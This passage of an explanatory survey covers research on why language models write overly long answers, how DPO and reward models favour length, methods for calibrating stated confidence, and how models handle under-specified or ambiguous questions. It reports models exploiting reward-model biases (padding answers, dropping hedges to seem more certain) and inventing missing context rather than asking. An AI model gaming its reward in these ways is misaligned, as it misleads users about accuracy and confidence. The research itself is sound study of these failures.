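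The preference for longer answers also depends on the task. Saito and colleagues cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave shorter summaries higher marks for faithfulness and coverage. Borisov and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiang and Lee in which the prompt already contained the answer to each mathematics question, but chat models wrote out needless calculations and sometimes made mistakes in them. GPT-4, acting as the judge, tended to prefer the long answers even when they were wrong and the short ones were right.

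### When a DPO model ranks its own answers

DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but researchers can calculate an implicit reward from a model trained with it. This reward depends on how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the reward is a sum over tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

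A longer answer adds more terms to this sum. If training made every token 1% more likely, a 100-token answer would have a reward of about β and a 300-token answer about 3β. The longer answer would get three times the reward even if it were no better.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found a strong correlation between the implicit reward and the length of the training answers, and argues that this makes DPO models verbose. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park and Ermon, 2024) also found that DPO exploits length significantly, and links this to answers that differ from those in the training data.

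The bias toward longer answers can grow when a model helps create its own training data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each prompt from models already trained with DPO. They then used the implicit reward to pick the best and worst answers as pairs for further training. The best answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the worst.

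No human raters chose these pairs. In the preference data used earlier to train the models with DPO, the winning and losing answers were almost equally long on average. This makes it less likely that the models copied an obvious length preference from their data, and it fits the argument that the implicit reward itself favors length. The researchers may also have widened the gap by keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

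Chen and colleagues expect repeated rounds to make the problem worse. If long answers win in one round, the next version of the model writes longer answers, and the longest of those win again. The 1,031-character gap is evidence of a strong bias in the training pairs, but it comes from the first round, so it doesn't measure how much a model's answers grow from round to round.

### Length from checkable tasks

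Answers can grow longer even when software checks them and there is no rater or reward model to favor length. The glossary entry *Elongation* suggests that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to reach the right answer, so a reward for correctness alone can favor length. This added length may be worth the extra computation.

The way developers average the training loss can favor a less useful kind of length. Each answer gets an advantage *A*, which is positive if its reward was above average for that prompt and negative if it was below. Some implementations average the loss over an answer's tokens before combining different answers, so each token has a weight of:

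$$w = \frac{A}{|y|}$$

When training divides an answer's advantage by its length, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a weight of −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages the longer answer's tokens only a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, it encourages the tokens of short ones most strongly. This gives the model some incentive to be brief when it is right and long when it is wrong. Dividing by a fixed number instead of the answer's length removes this incentive. Measuring the size of the effect requires experiments that compare the two methods.

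Most of this growth is in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which doesn't necessarily make the visible answer longer. When a user sent only "1" to Olmo 3.1, an open reasoning model, the model wrote several paragraphs of reasoning about what the user might want, then replied, "How can I help you? Ask me anything!"

The YapBench results include 14 models tested with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, the overall excess in the visible answer was lower for eight models and higher for six, and the difference was less than 10% for ten of the 14. But DeepSeek V3.2's excess fell from 426 to 215 characters, and Qwen-Plus's rose from 267 to 800. Reasoning modes therefore don't seem to be a general cause of long visible answers.

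### Do models use more words when they are unsure?

People who are unsure of an answer often talk around it. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) looked for similar behavior in 14 language models and called it "verbosity compensation".

The researchers collected questions with very short answers from five datasets. Four required models to find information in long texts, such as scientific papers and books, and the fifth came from MMLU. The researchers told the models to be as concise as possible and to use a single phrase if they could. They counted any response longer than three tokens as verbose.

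All the models gave some verbose responses. Llama-3-70B gave them least often, on 14% of questions. GPT-4o averaged 29% but reached 50% on one dataset, and the paper's abstract reports the 50% figure for "GPT-4". The paper gives an average of 74% for Mistral-7B, but its results for the five datasets average about 54%.

Zhang and colleagues also examined verbose responses that were not fully correct and sorted them into five types. The table gives examples of four, and the fifth is unnecessary formatting, such as quotation marks.

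| Type | Question | Right answer | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
| Several guesses | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Repeated question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| Extra detail | Which NFL player holds the 40-yard dash record? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |

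The vague answer and the list of guesses look like ways of handling uncertainty, while the other two look more like ordinary wrong answers with a few extra words.

Verbose responses were less accurate than concise ones. Their recall, the share of the words in the right answer that also appear in the response, was on average 12 percentage points lower, and it was lower in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. A longer response has more chances to include the right words, so recall should favor verbose responses, which makes the gap more convincing. More capable models did not consistently have smaller gaps.

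The researchers found that uncertainty rose with the length of the response on two measures. For three open models, they used perplexity, which is higher when a model gives its own words lower probabilities. For a closed model, they measured how much its repeated answers differed. An informal look at the probabilities suggested a possible reason. When a model was unsure, no informative first word stood out, so it often began with a safer word that carried little information. A sentence that starts this way usually can't end after one or two words, so the response gets longer.

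This is a correlation, and difficult questions could cause both the uncertainty and the extra words. It also comes from models told to answer in a phrase. In ordinary use, a 300-word reply may be long because training favors length, whether or not the model is sure. Length is therefore probably a much weaker sign of uncertainty in everyday chats than in this experiment. Yet longer explanations tend to make readers more confident in an answer.

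The study by Neergaard and colleagues has "length" in its title, but it varied the number of turns in a conversation, not the number of words in an answer, so it can't settle this question. When the earlier turns were only neutral confirmations, all three models became more accurate relative to their errors as the conversation grew.

### Does wordiness make large models less accurate?

Zhang and colleagues compared answers that happened to differ in length. A stronger test is to change the length and see whether accuracy changes. Hakim (2026) did this in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*. Press reports that larger models lose accuracy by writing too much are based on this experiment.

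Hakim gave 1,485 problems from five benchmarks to 31 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, small models beat large ones by an average of 28 percentage points. The large models also wrote more on these problems, averaging 202 tokens to the small models' 127.

Hakim then tested three small and four large models on these 115 problems, with and without a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. With the limit, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5% and the small models' fell by about 3 points, so the small models' lead shrank from 44.2 to 14.8 points. Asking for only the answer reduced the lead to 7.8 points, but accuracy fell for both groups, which suggests that some written working was useful.

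The results varied a great deal by benchmark. A negative lead in the table means the large models did better.

| Benchmark | Problems where small models did better | Small models' lead, no limit (points) | Small models' lead, short answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
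| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

The reversals in the paper's title come from MMLU-STEM and GSM8K, which together had only 24 of these problems. On BoolQ, the limit made no real difference. Hakim suggests BoolQ questions require a model to combine information from several sentences, so the extra words are useful.

The gain of 26 points applies only to problems that Hakim selected because large models had done badly on them. Averaged over all 1,485 problems, it would be about 2 points, and only if short answers did no harm on the rest. The experiment did not test whether they would, and large models had done better than small ones on 715 of those other problems. Selection may also have inflated the gain, because when a model gets a question wrong with one prompt, almost any change to the prompt will sometimes produce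 the right answer. Hakim chose some of the large models because they were especially prone to this problem, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

The study is still reasonable evidence that asking for less text can help some large models on some questions, but it doesn't explain why they write too much. Hakim calls RLHF "a plausible origin", on the theory that larger models are better at learning what a length-biased reward favors. That theory fits the results of Singhal and colleagues, but they trained models of only one size, and Hakim did not compare models before and after RLHF. To test it, researchers would need to train small and large models on the same preference data and check whether the large models' answers gain more unnecessary length.

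## Can the overconfidence and the length be corrected without making answers worse?

Developers can reduce both overconfidence and length, at least in small open models. Rewarding models during training for stating their confidence accurately has cut calibration error sharply with little loss of accuracy. Shortening answers is riskier. In one experiment, a penalty on length also made a model more confident and much less accurate on factual questions.

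### What changing the temperature can repair

The easiest correction doesn't change the model's weights. Developers choose a temperature using questions with known answers, then apply it to make the model's probabilities less extreme. This largely worked for the RLHF models that Kadavath and colleagues studied, and it suits any model whose probabilities are too extreme but still higher for answers that are more likely to be correct.

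Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report a case of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 72% of comparisons, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.36. Rescaling could remove much of that error without retraining.

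Rescaling can't make a model better at ranking its answers by confidence, however. Suppose a model chooses between two options and gives its choice a 90% probability on every question. It gets 80 of 100 easy questions right and 40 of 100 hard ones. Any temperature changes the 90% to the same new figure for both groups. 60% would match the overall accuracy, but it would be 20 points too low for the easy questions and 20 too high for the hard ones.

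A single temperature also can't correct both underconfidence and overconfidence. When they reasoned in writing, the tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues studied were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems.

Softening the probabilities may not correct a sentence such as "I am 95% sure" either. Developers could rescale the stated figures instead, but this works only if those figures help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its stated confidence distinguished them no better than chance. Rescaling such figures would do little more than give every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy.

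### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues therefore changed the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence figure *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as:

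$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The reward is highest when the stated confidence equals *p*. It is then *p*², so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The table shows why both parts of the reward matter. It gives the average reward on a question where answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. The last column replaces the Brier score with a logarithmic score, the kind used in next-token training.

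| Answer and stated confidence | Correctness only | RLCR | Brier score only | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| A, 90% | 0.60 | 0.27 | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| B, 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| A deliberately wrong answer, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward for correctness alone is the same whether the model states 60% or 90% confidence. With the Brier score alone, the model scores highest by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score has the same problem on hard questions, because its penalty can exceed the one point for a right answer. Of the four rewards, only RLCR's is highest when the model gives answer A and states 60% confidence.

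RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns a positive average reward if the model states 10% confidence. In that case, the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed would favor "I don't know", whereas RLCR favors a guess with a low confidence figure. A product that shows users the answer without the figure would lose the benefit.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary training in two experiments, one on HotpotQA and one on mathematics. For HotpotQA, they removed one or both of the necessary passages from most examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. In the table, "other tests" are question sets they did not use for training.

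| Training | Accuracy, same kind of task (%) | ECE, same kind of task | Accuracy, other tests (%) | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with HotpotQA training) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| None (compared with mathematics training) | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
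| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

The loss of accuracy on the trained task was less than one percentage point in both experiments. On other tests, RLCR was 2.3 points more accurate than ordinary training after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points less accurate after training on mathematics, so it did not consistently reduce accuracy. But a calibration error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large, and on unfamiliar tests the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

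A second model trained only to judge the first one's answers did about as well as RLCR in some respects. On mathematics its calibration error was also 0.10, and it scored the right answer above the wrong one in 78% of comparisons, against 67% for RLCR. But this approach requires training and running two large models.

RLCR also makes responses longer. On HotpotQA, they averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary training, mostly because of the uncertainty analysis. When the researchers told the model to skip this analysis, the average fell to 113 tokens, but the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. A product could instead hide the analysis and show only the answer and the confidence figure.

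### Rewarding agreement between right answers

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found that a model trained with RLCR stated different confidence figures for answers with the same meaning. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), trains the model's sampling confidence instead of having it state a figure.

During training, the model answers each question eight times. For answer *j*, let *c<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *a<sub>j</sub>* be the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. The reward is:

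$$R_j = c_j + \lambda\,\bigl[c_j a_j + (1-c_j)(1-a_j)\bigr]$$

Agreement with the other answers raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. If three answers are right, four repeat the same mistake and one makes a different mistake, then with λ = 1 each right answer gets 1.29, each repeated mistake 0.57 and the isolated mistake 1.00. Ordinary training would give every wrong answer zero, so it wouldn't discourage repeated mistakes more than isolated ones.

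If the weight λ is above 1, a wrong answer can earn more than the right one. In a group where only one of the eight answers is right and the other seven are all different, the right answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns λ. Yu and colleagues raise λ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, so the right answer earns the most at first, when groups like this are likely to be common. When they used the agreement term alone, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% after 2,000 training examples.

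With both terms, CSR cut Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.295 to 0.098, while training on correctness alone reached 0.257. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 27.0% with CSR and to 30.8% with correctness alone. Averaged across four question sets, the calibration errors of the three models tested fell from 0.17–0.26 to 0.11–0.13, and accuracy was at most 2 points lower than after training on correctness alone.

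CSR also had a lower average calibration error than RLCR on all three models, but the results aren't directly comparable because CSR's confidence came from 16 answers to each question and RLCR's from a number stated in a single answer. Unlike Damani and colleagues, Yu and colleagues gave the models no passages and started from instruction-tuned models. With this set-up, RLCR left Qwen2.5-7B with a calibration error of 0.24 on HotpotQA, far above the 0.03 that Damani and colleagues reported.

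Someone who asks a CSR model one question still gets one answer with no sign of doubt. Users see the improvement only if the product samples several answers, compares their meanings and reports the result. Comparing each pair of 16 answers takes 120 judgments per question. Yu and colleagues replaced the judge with a simple measure of word overlap and got nearly the same calibration, but confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, especially when answers were full sentences. They tested only questions with short answers.

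### Making DPO discount length

For length, Park, Ermon and colleagues changed DPO so that each token has a cost α. With *r̂* for the implicit reward, *y<sub>w</sub>* for the preferred answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* for the rejected one, the loss becomes:

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the preferred answer is longer, the extra term lowers the loss before the model has learned anything, so the pair has less influence on training. At the start of ordinary DPO, every pair has a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01 and a length difference of 100 tokens, the weight falls to 0.27 if the preferred answer is longer and rises to 0.73 if it is shorter.

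Park and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using one dataset of dialogues and one of summaries. Preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 80 and 76 tokens in the dialogues. Yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The corrected version's answers were much closer in length to the SFT model's.

GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the data. The correction slightly raised the win rate on dialogues and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Keeping a similar win rate with shorter answers is a good result because GPT-4 tends to favor longer ones. The corrected models' win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogues and nearly 15% higher on summaries than those of ordinary DPO models whose answers were equally short because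 of a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model. These win rates reflect GPT-4's preferences and don't measure accuracy or calibration.

Evaluators can make a similar correction when they compare finished models. To get a length-controlled win rate, they estimate how much the difference in length affects the judge's choices, then calculate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Suppose a model wins 65% of comparisons, which is 0.62 in log-odds, and its extra length accounts for 0.40 of that. The remaining 0.22 corresponds to a win rate of about 55%.

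Controlling win rates for length gives developers less reason to pad answers for a leaderboard, but it can remove credit for useful detail, since extra length sometimes helps make an answer better. A length-controlled win rate also doesn't measure whether the shorter answers are more confident.

### Removing length from a reward model

A different approach corrects the reward model before any training with it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave reward models pairs of correct solutions to GSM8K problems, one concise and one verbose. They averaged the models' internal activations for each kind and used the difference as a "length direction" **p**, scaled to length 1. They then removed this direction from the activations **h** that determine the reward:

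$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

To test the result, they measured how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one. The concise solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose ones 477. The table gives accuracy before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answers (%) | Verbose correct answers (%) |
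|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The correction raised accuracy on verbose correct answers for all four newer models, though not significantly for Skywork-Llama-8B. It changed their accuracy on concise correct answers by less than 1 point.

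The newer models had been less accurate on verbose answers than on concise ones, the opposite of the usual length bias. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected to prevent a preference for length. DeBERTa, an older model, had the usual bias. It did no better than guessing on concise answers, and its 84% accuracy on verbose ones disappeared when the length direction was removed, so it had apparently been rewarding length rather than correctness.

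When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new GSM8K problems, the correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. On RewardBench2, a broader test of reward models, average accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues did not train a chat model with the corrected rewards, which would be a much harder test for any remaining flaws.

### What happens when only length is penalized

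Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can push training toward another. Length, confidence and agreement with the user are partly related, and a reward model may give higher scores to several of them at once. If developers penalize length, the chat model can still raise its reward by sounding more certain.

They tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the table above. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted a penalty for length:

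$$R = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated each run four times. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 80 | 84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (%) | 56 | 41 |
| Right answer has higher confidence than wrong one (%) | 72 | 65 |

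Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. But the penalty caused the damage, since training without it left stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged.

Independent evidence supports part of the explanation. Fein and colleagues had found that the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B penalizes hedging. When "I'm not entirely sure" was added to correct answers, the model preferred them to incorrect ones less often, by 27 percentage points. Dropping a hedge therefore raises the reward model's score and uses fewer tokens.

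The evidence for a shift from length to confidence is weaker than the evidence of harm, though. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. The penalty is the same for every token, useful or not. With λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens raises the reward by 2.7 points, so the model may have dropped text that helped it reach the right answer. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish such overcorrection from substitution, in which another bias grows, but both could have happened here. The experiment also covers only one small model and one reward model.

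Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score from a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, because the result also depends on the model that developers train. Developers usually test reward models on a fixed set of answers, but training produces new ones. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little relation to length on the answers in their data, but on the trained models' own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward, even with their correction.

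None of the 30 published corrections reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution, where reducing one bias increases another. Twelve showed an improvement in trained or selected answers, but their evaluations didn't cover all the other biases that might have grown. The missing evidence doesn't mean those corrections failed.

One response is to correct several biases together. Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length, position, hedging and stated confidence from their reward models together, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell by only about 1 point. But this is again a test on fixed answers. Lamparth and colleagues accept that joint corrections leave fewer biases to exploit, but argue that a successful one shows only that no measured bias grew. Joint corrections are likely to leave out sycophancy, because Fein and colleagues could not remove it without also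 reducing agreement with users who were right. They can also discard useful information when the features they remove are related to quality.

Correcting both together is therefore a partial solution at best, and developers need to test it on the answers a model gives after training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of those answers, with at least two different starting models. For questions with known answers, a reward that includes correctness, as RLCR's does, would also discourage a model from sacrificing accuracy for brevity, but this check isn't available for open-ended requests.

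### What users and developers can do now

Asking for a short answer doesn't retrain the model, so the losses from the length penalty don't carry over directly. But models follow such requests imperfectly, as Zhang and colleagues found when they asked for a single phrase. Hakim's word limits helped large models on a small, selected set of problems, while asking for only the answer lowered accuracy. It is safer to ask the model to work through a hard problem first and then give a short conclusion.

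Some AI companies offer a verbosity setting instead, such as the low, medium and high levels that OpenAI introduced for developers with GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues and Hakim tested written instructions, so their results don't show how such a setting affects accuracy. Developers can run the same questions at each level and compare accuracy, confidence and length.

It is easy to ask a model for a probability, but the number it gives may not be informative. Damani and colleagues asked their ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a probability. Its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other tests, but accuracy fell by about 1 point and responses became longer. Training with RLCR reduced the error far more, even without the analysis.

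Asking the same question several times is often more informative. Yu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from three instruction-tuned models, without further training. They compared pairs of questions, one that the model usually got right and one that it usually got wrong. In 74% to 79% of pairs, the model's answers agreed with each other more on the question it usually got right. A user can try this in separate chats, where the model can't see its earlier answers, though a few attempts give a rougher estimate than 16.

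## What do models do when a request leaves out something that matters?

Most models answer anyway. In ordinary chat, they usually pick one reading of the request or make up the missing detail. They rarely ask for clarification. Recent agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, vary more. In one test, one model asked questions in about half of its sessions and another asked none.

### How often do people leave something out?

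Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, estimated how common such requests are. They drew 600 English queries at random from OpenAssistant and had a language model sort them by how much information was missing. More than 23% were critically under-specified, meaning a high-quality answer would be difficult without the missing information. One user asked for places to park near 72nd Street, and another asked why a friend barely talked to them anymore.

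This figure is rough, because with 600 queries chance alone could move it by about 3 percentage points in either direction. The researchers also tested the sorting model on invented queries and left a check by human judges for future work. They suspect the share is higher among new users, because many OpenAssistant volunteers had experience writing prompts.

### Five ways to respond

Herlihy and colleagues use the question "Is my outfit appropriate for the event I'm attending tonight?" to compare ways a chatbot can respond to an under-specified request. The table lists their main strategies, with invented replies as illustrations.

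| Strategy | What the model does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Declines to answer | "I can't judge outfits." |
| Answer directly | Gives an answer without questions or conditions | "Yes, it's a great choice!" |
| Hedge | Gives several answers, each for a different case | "For a wedding, wear a suit. For a barbecue, jeans are fine. For a concert..." |
| Clarify | Asks up to three questions | "What is the event, and what are you wearing?" |
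| Interrogate | Asks more than three questions | "What is the event? Where is it? Who will be there? What's the weather? Is there a dress code?" |

Each strategy has a drawback for the user. A direct answer is easy to read but may be wrong for the event. A hedged answer may contain the right advice, but the user has to find it. Questions take effort to answer, and a long list of them may be more trouble than the advice is worth.

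Herlihy and colleagues gave GPT-4 real queries and invented requests for recommendations of films, gifts and plants. The model asked for clarification or hedged somewhat more often when more information was missing, but answering directly was by far its most common response, even to critically under-specified requests.

The next experiment tested whether asking questions would have led to better recommendations. In each conversation, a simulated user wanted a film that met up to four requirements but mentioned only some of them. GPT-4 ran with its default instructions, an instruction to ask about at most three important factors, or an instruction to hedge. If GPT-4 asked questions, another language model played the user and revealed the requirements GPT-4 had asked about. GPT-4 then recommended films, and its score was the average share of the requirements that each film met.

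Conversations that began with a question scored nothing in the first step, because GPT-4 had not recommended anything yet. In the second step, they scored much higher than conversations that began with an answer, especially when the user had mentioned at most one requirement. Hedged answers scored lower than direct ones, partly because of the scoring method. If a hedged answer lists four films and only one fits, the other three lower its average score, even though a user could pick the right one.

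Clarifying replies were also the shortest on average. Direct answers to critically under-specified requests were the longest, because GPT-4 added explanations and more recommendations. Missing information can therefore make an answer longer even when the answer doesn't mention the gap. GPT-5 was also wordy on the nearly empty prompts in YapBench.

It was hard to get GPT-4 to ask the right number of questions. Telling it to consider whether it had enough information hardly changed its behavior. Telling it to ask about important factors only if the user hadn't specified them worked better, and it still answered complete requests directly. But when a lot was missing, it often asked more than three questions. The simulated user answered them all truthfully, no matter how many there were, so the experiment probably overstates how well this instruction would work with some real users.

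### Do models notice that a question is ambiguous?

A model might not ask for clarification because it doesn't notice the ambiguity, or because it notices and answers anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie tried to separate these explanations using 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Ten models first answered the questions and then, in a separate test, judged whether each was ambiguous. Su and Cardie ran both tests with and without related Wikipedia passages.

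Eight of the ten models recognized between 60% and about 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them. But when asked to answer them, seven of the ten answered more than 95%, and no model asked for clarification on more than 5%.

The table shows results without passages, except for the last column. "Flagged" means the model called the question ambiguous when asked to judge it.

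| Model | Flagged ambiguous questions (%) | Flagged clear questions (%) | Asked about ambiguous questions (%) | Asked, with passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
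| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The second column shows how often the models also flagged clear questions, which makes their recognition of ambiguous ones less impressive. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did best, with differences of about 24 percentage points. The people who labeled the questions may have missed second readings in some of the clear ones, but GPT-4o also flagged 65% of the questions that people had rewritten to remove an ambiguity. When a model calls a question ambiguous after being asked, that is therefore only partial evidence that it can identify which questions are ambiguous.

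The few clarifying questions were also poorly matched to the questions that needed them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which responded with clarifying questions most often, did so for 5.4% of the clear questions and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones.

Most models already asked few clarifying questions, and they asked even fewer when given passages. Several also became less likely to call a question ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions without passages but only 62% with them. Su and Cardie think that models treat the presence of a passage as a sign that they can answer, even though a passage about one version of a film doesn't show which version the user meant. This effect matters for chat products that search the web before they reply.

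The exact rates are uncertain because another model, GPT-5-nano, classified the replies, and its labels are inconsistent. It labeled almost none of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as refusals or clarifying questions, so about 99% should have been labeled as answers only, but just 92% were. This 7-point gap is larger than any of the clarification rates, so the ranking of the models by clarification rate is unreliable. Only a much larger error would overturn the finding that the models mostly answered.

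Most of the models are also old, dating from 2025 or earlier. It's unclear which Claude versions were tested, because the paper's text refers to Claude 3.5 models but one of its tables lists Claude 4.5.

### Questions that no guess can answer

A guess about an ambiguous question can turn out to be what the user meant, but other requests leave out a fact needed to calculate the answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The owner doesn't state the dog's weight, so any specific dose in the answer would be made up.

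AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some are under-specified, while others rest on a false premise, ask about recent events or have no known answer. A reply counted as abstention if it asked for information, expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or answered only in part. Even by this generous standard, the models often failed to abstain. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

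Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average when they compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, which the training had focused on. The models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but not in their final answers, and they sometimes invented the missing context. When the researchers let one of these models, s1.1, reason for longer, it got more of the answerable questions right, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

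The study also measured abstention at different stages of Tülu 3's training. SFT and DPO improved abstention for most kinds of questions. But when the context lacked a necessary detail, abstention dropped sharply during SFT, possibly because the training examples contained few such prompts. The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, reduced abstention further. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged all the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between stages or models may not be real.

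Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, measured what happens to the length of a response when a necessary fact is missing. In their definition, a question *Q* with the premises *P* has exactly one valid answer, and without the premise *P<sub>i</sub>* it no longer does:

$$|\mathcal{F}(P,Q)| = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad |\mathcal{F}(P \setminus \{P_i\},Q)| \neq 1$$

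Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of answers that follow logically from the premises. For example, no one can work out how far a runner sprints in a week without knowing the length of each sprint. The researchers removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and checked that it could no longer be solved. The table compares the original problems with the altered ones. The last column is the share of altered problems where the model identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing number.

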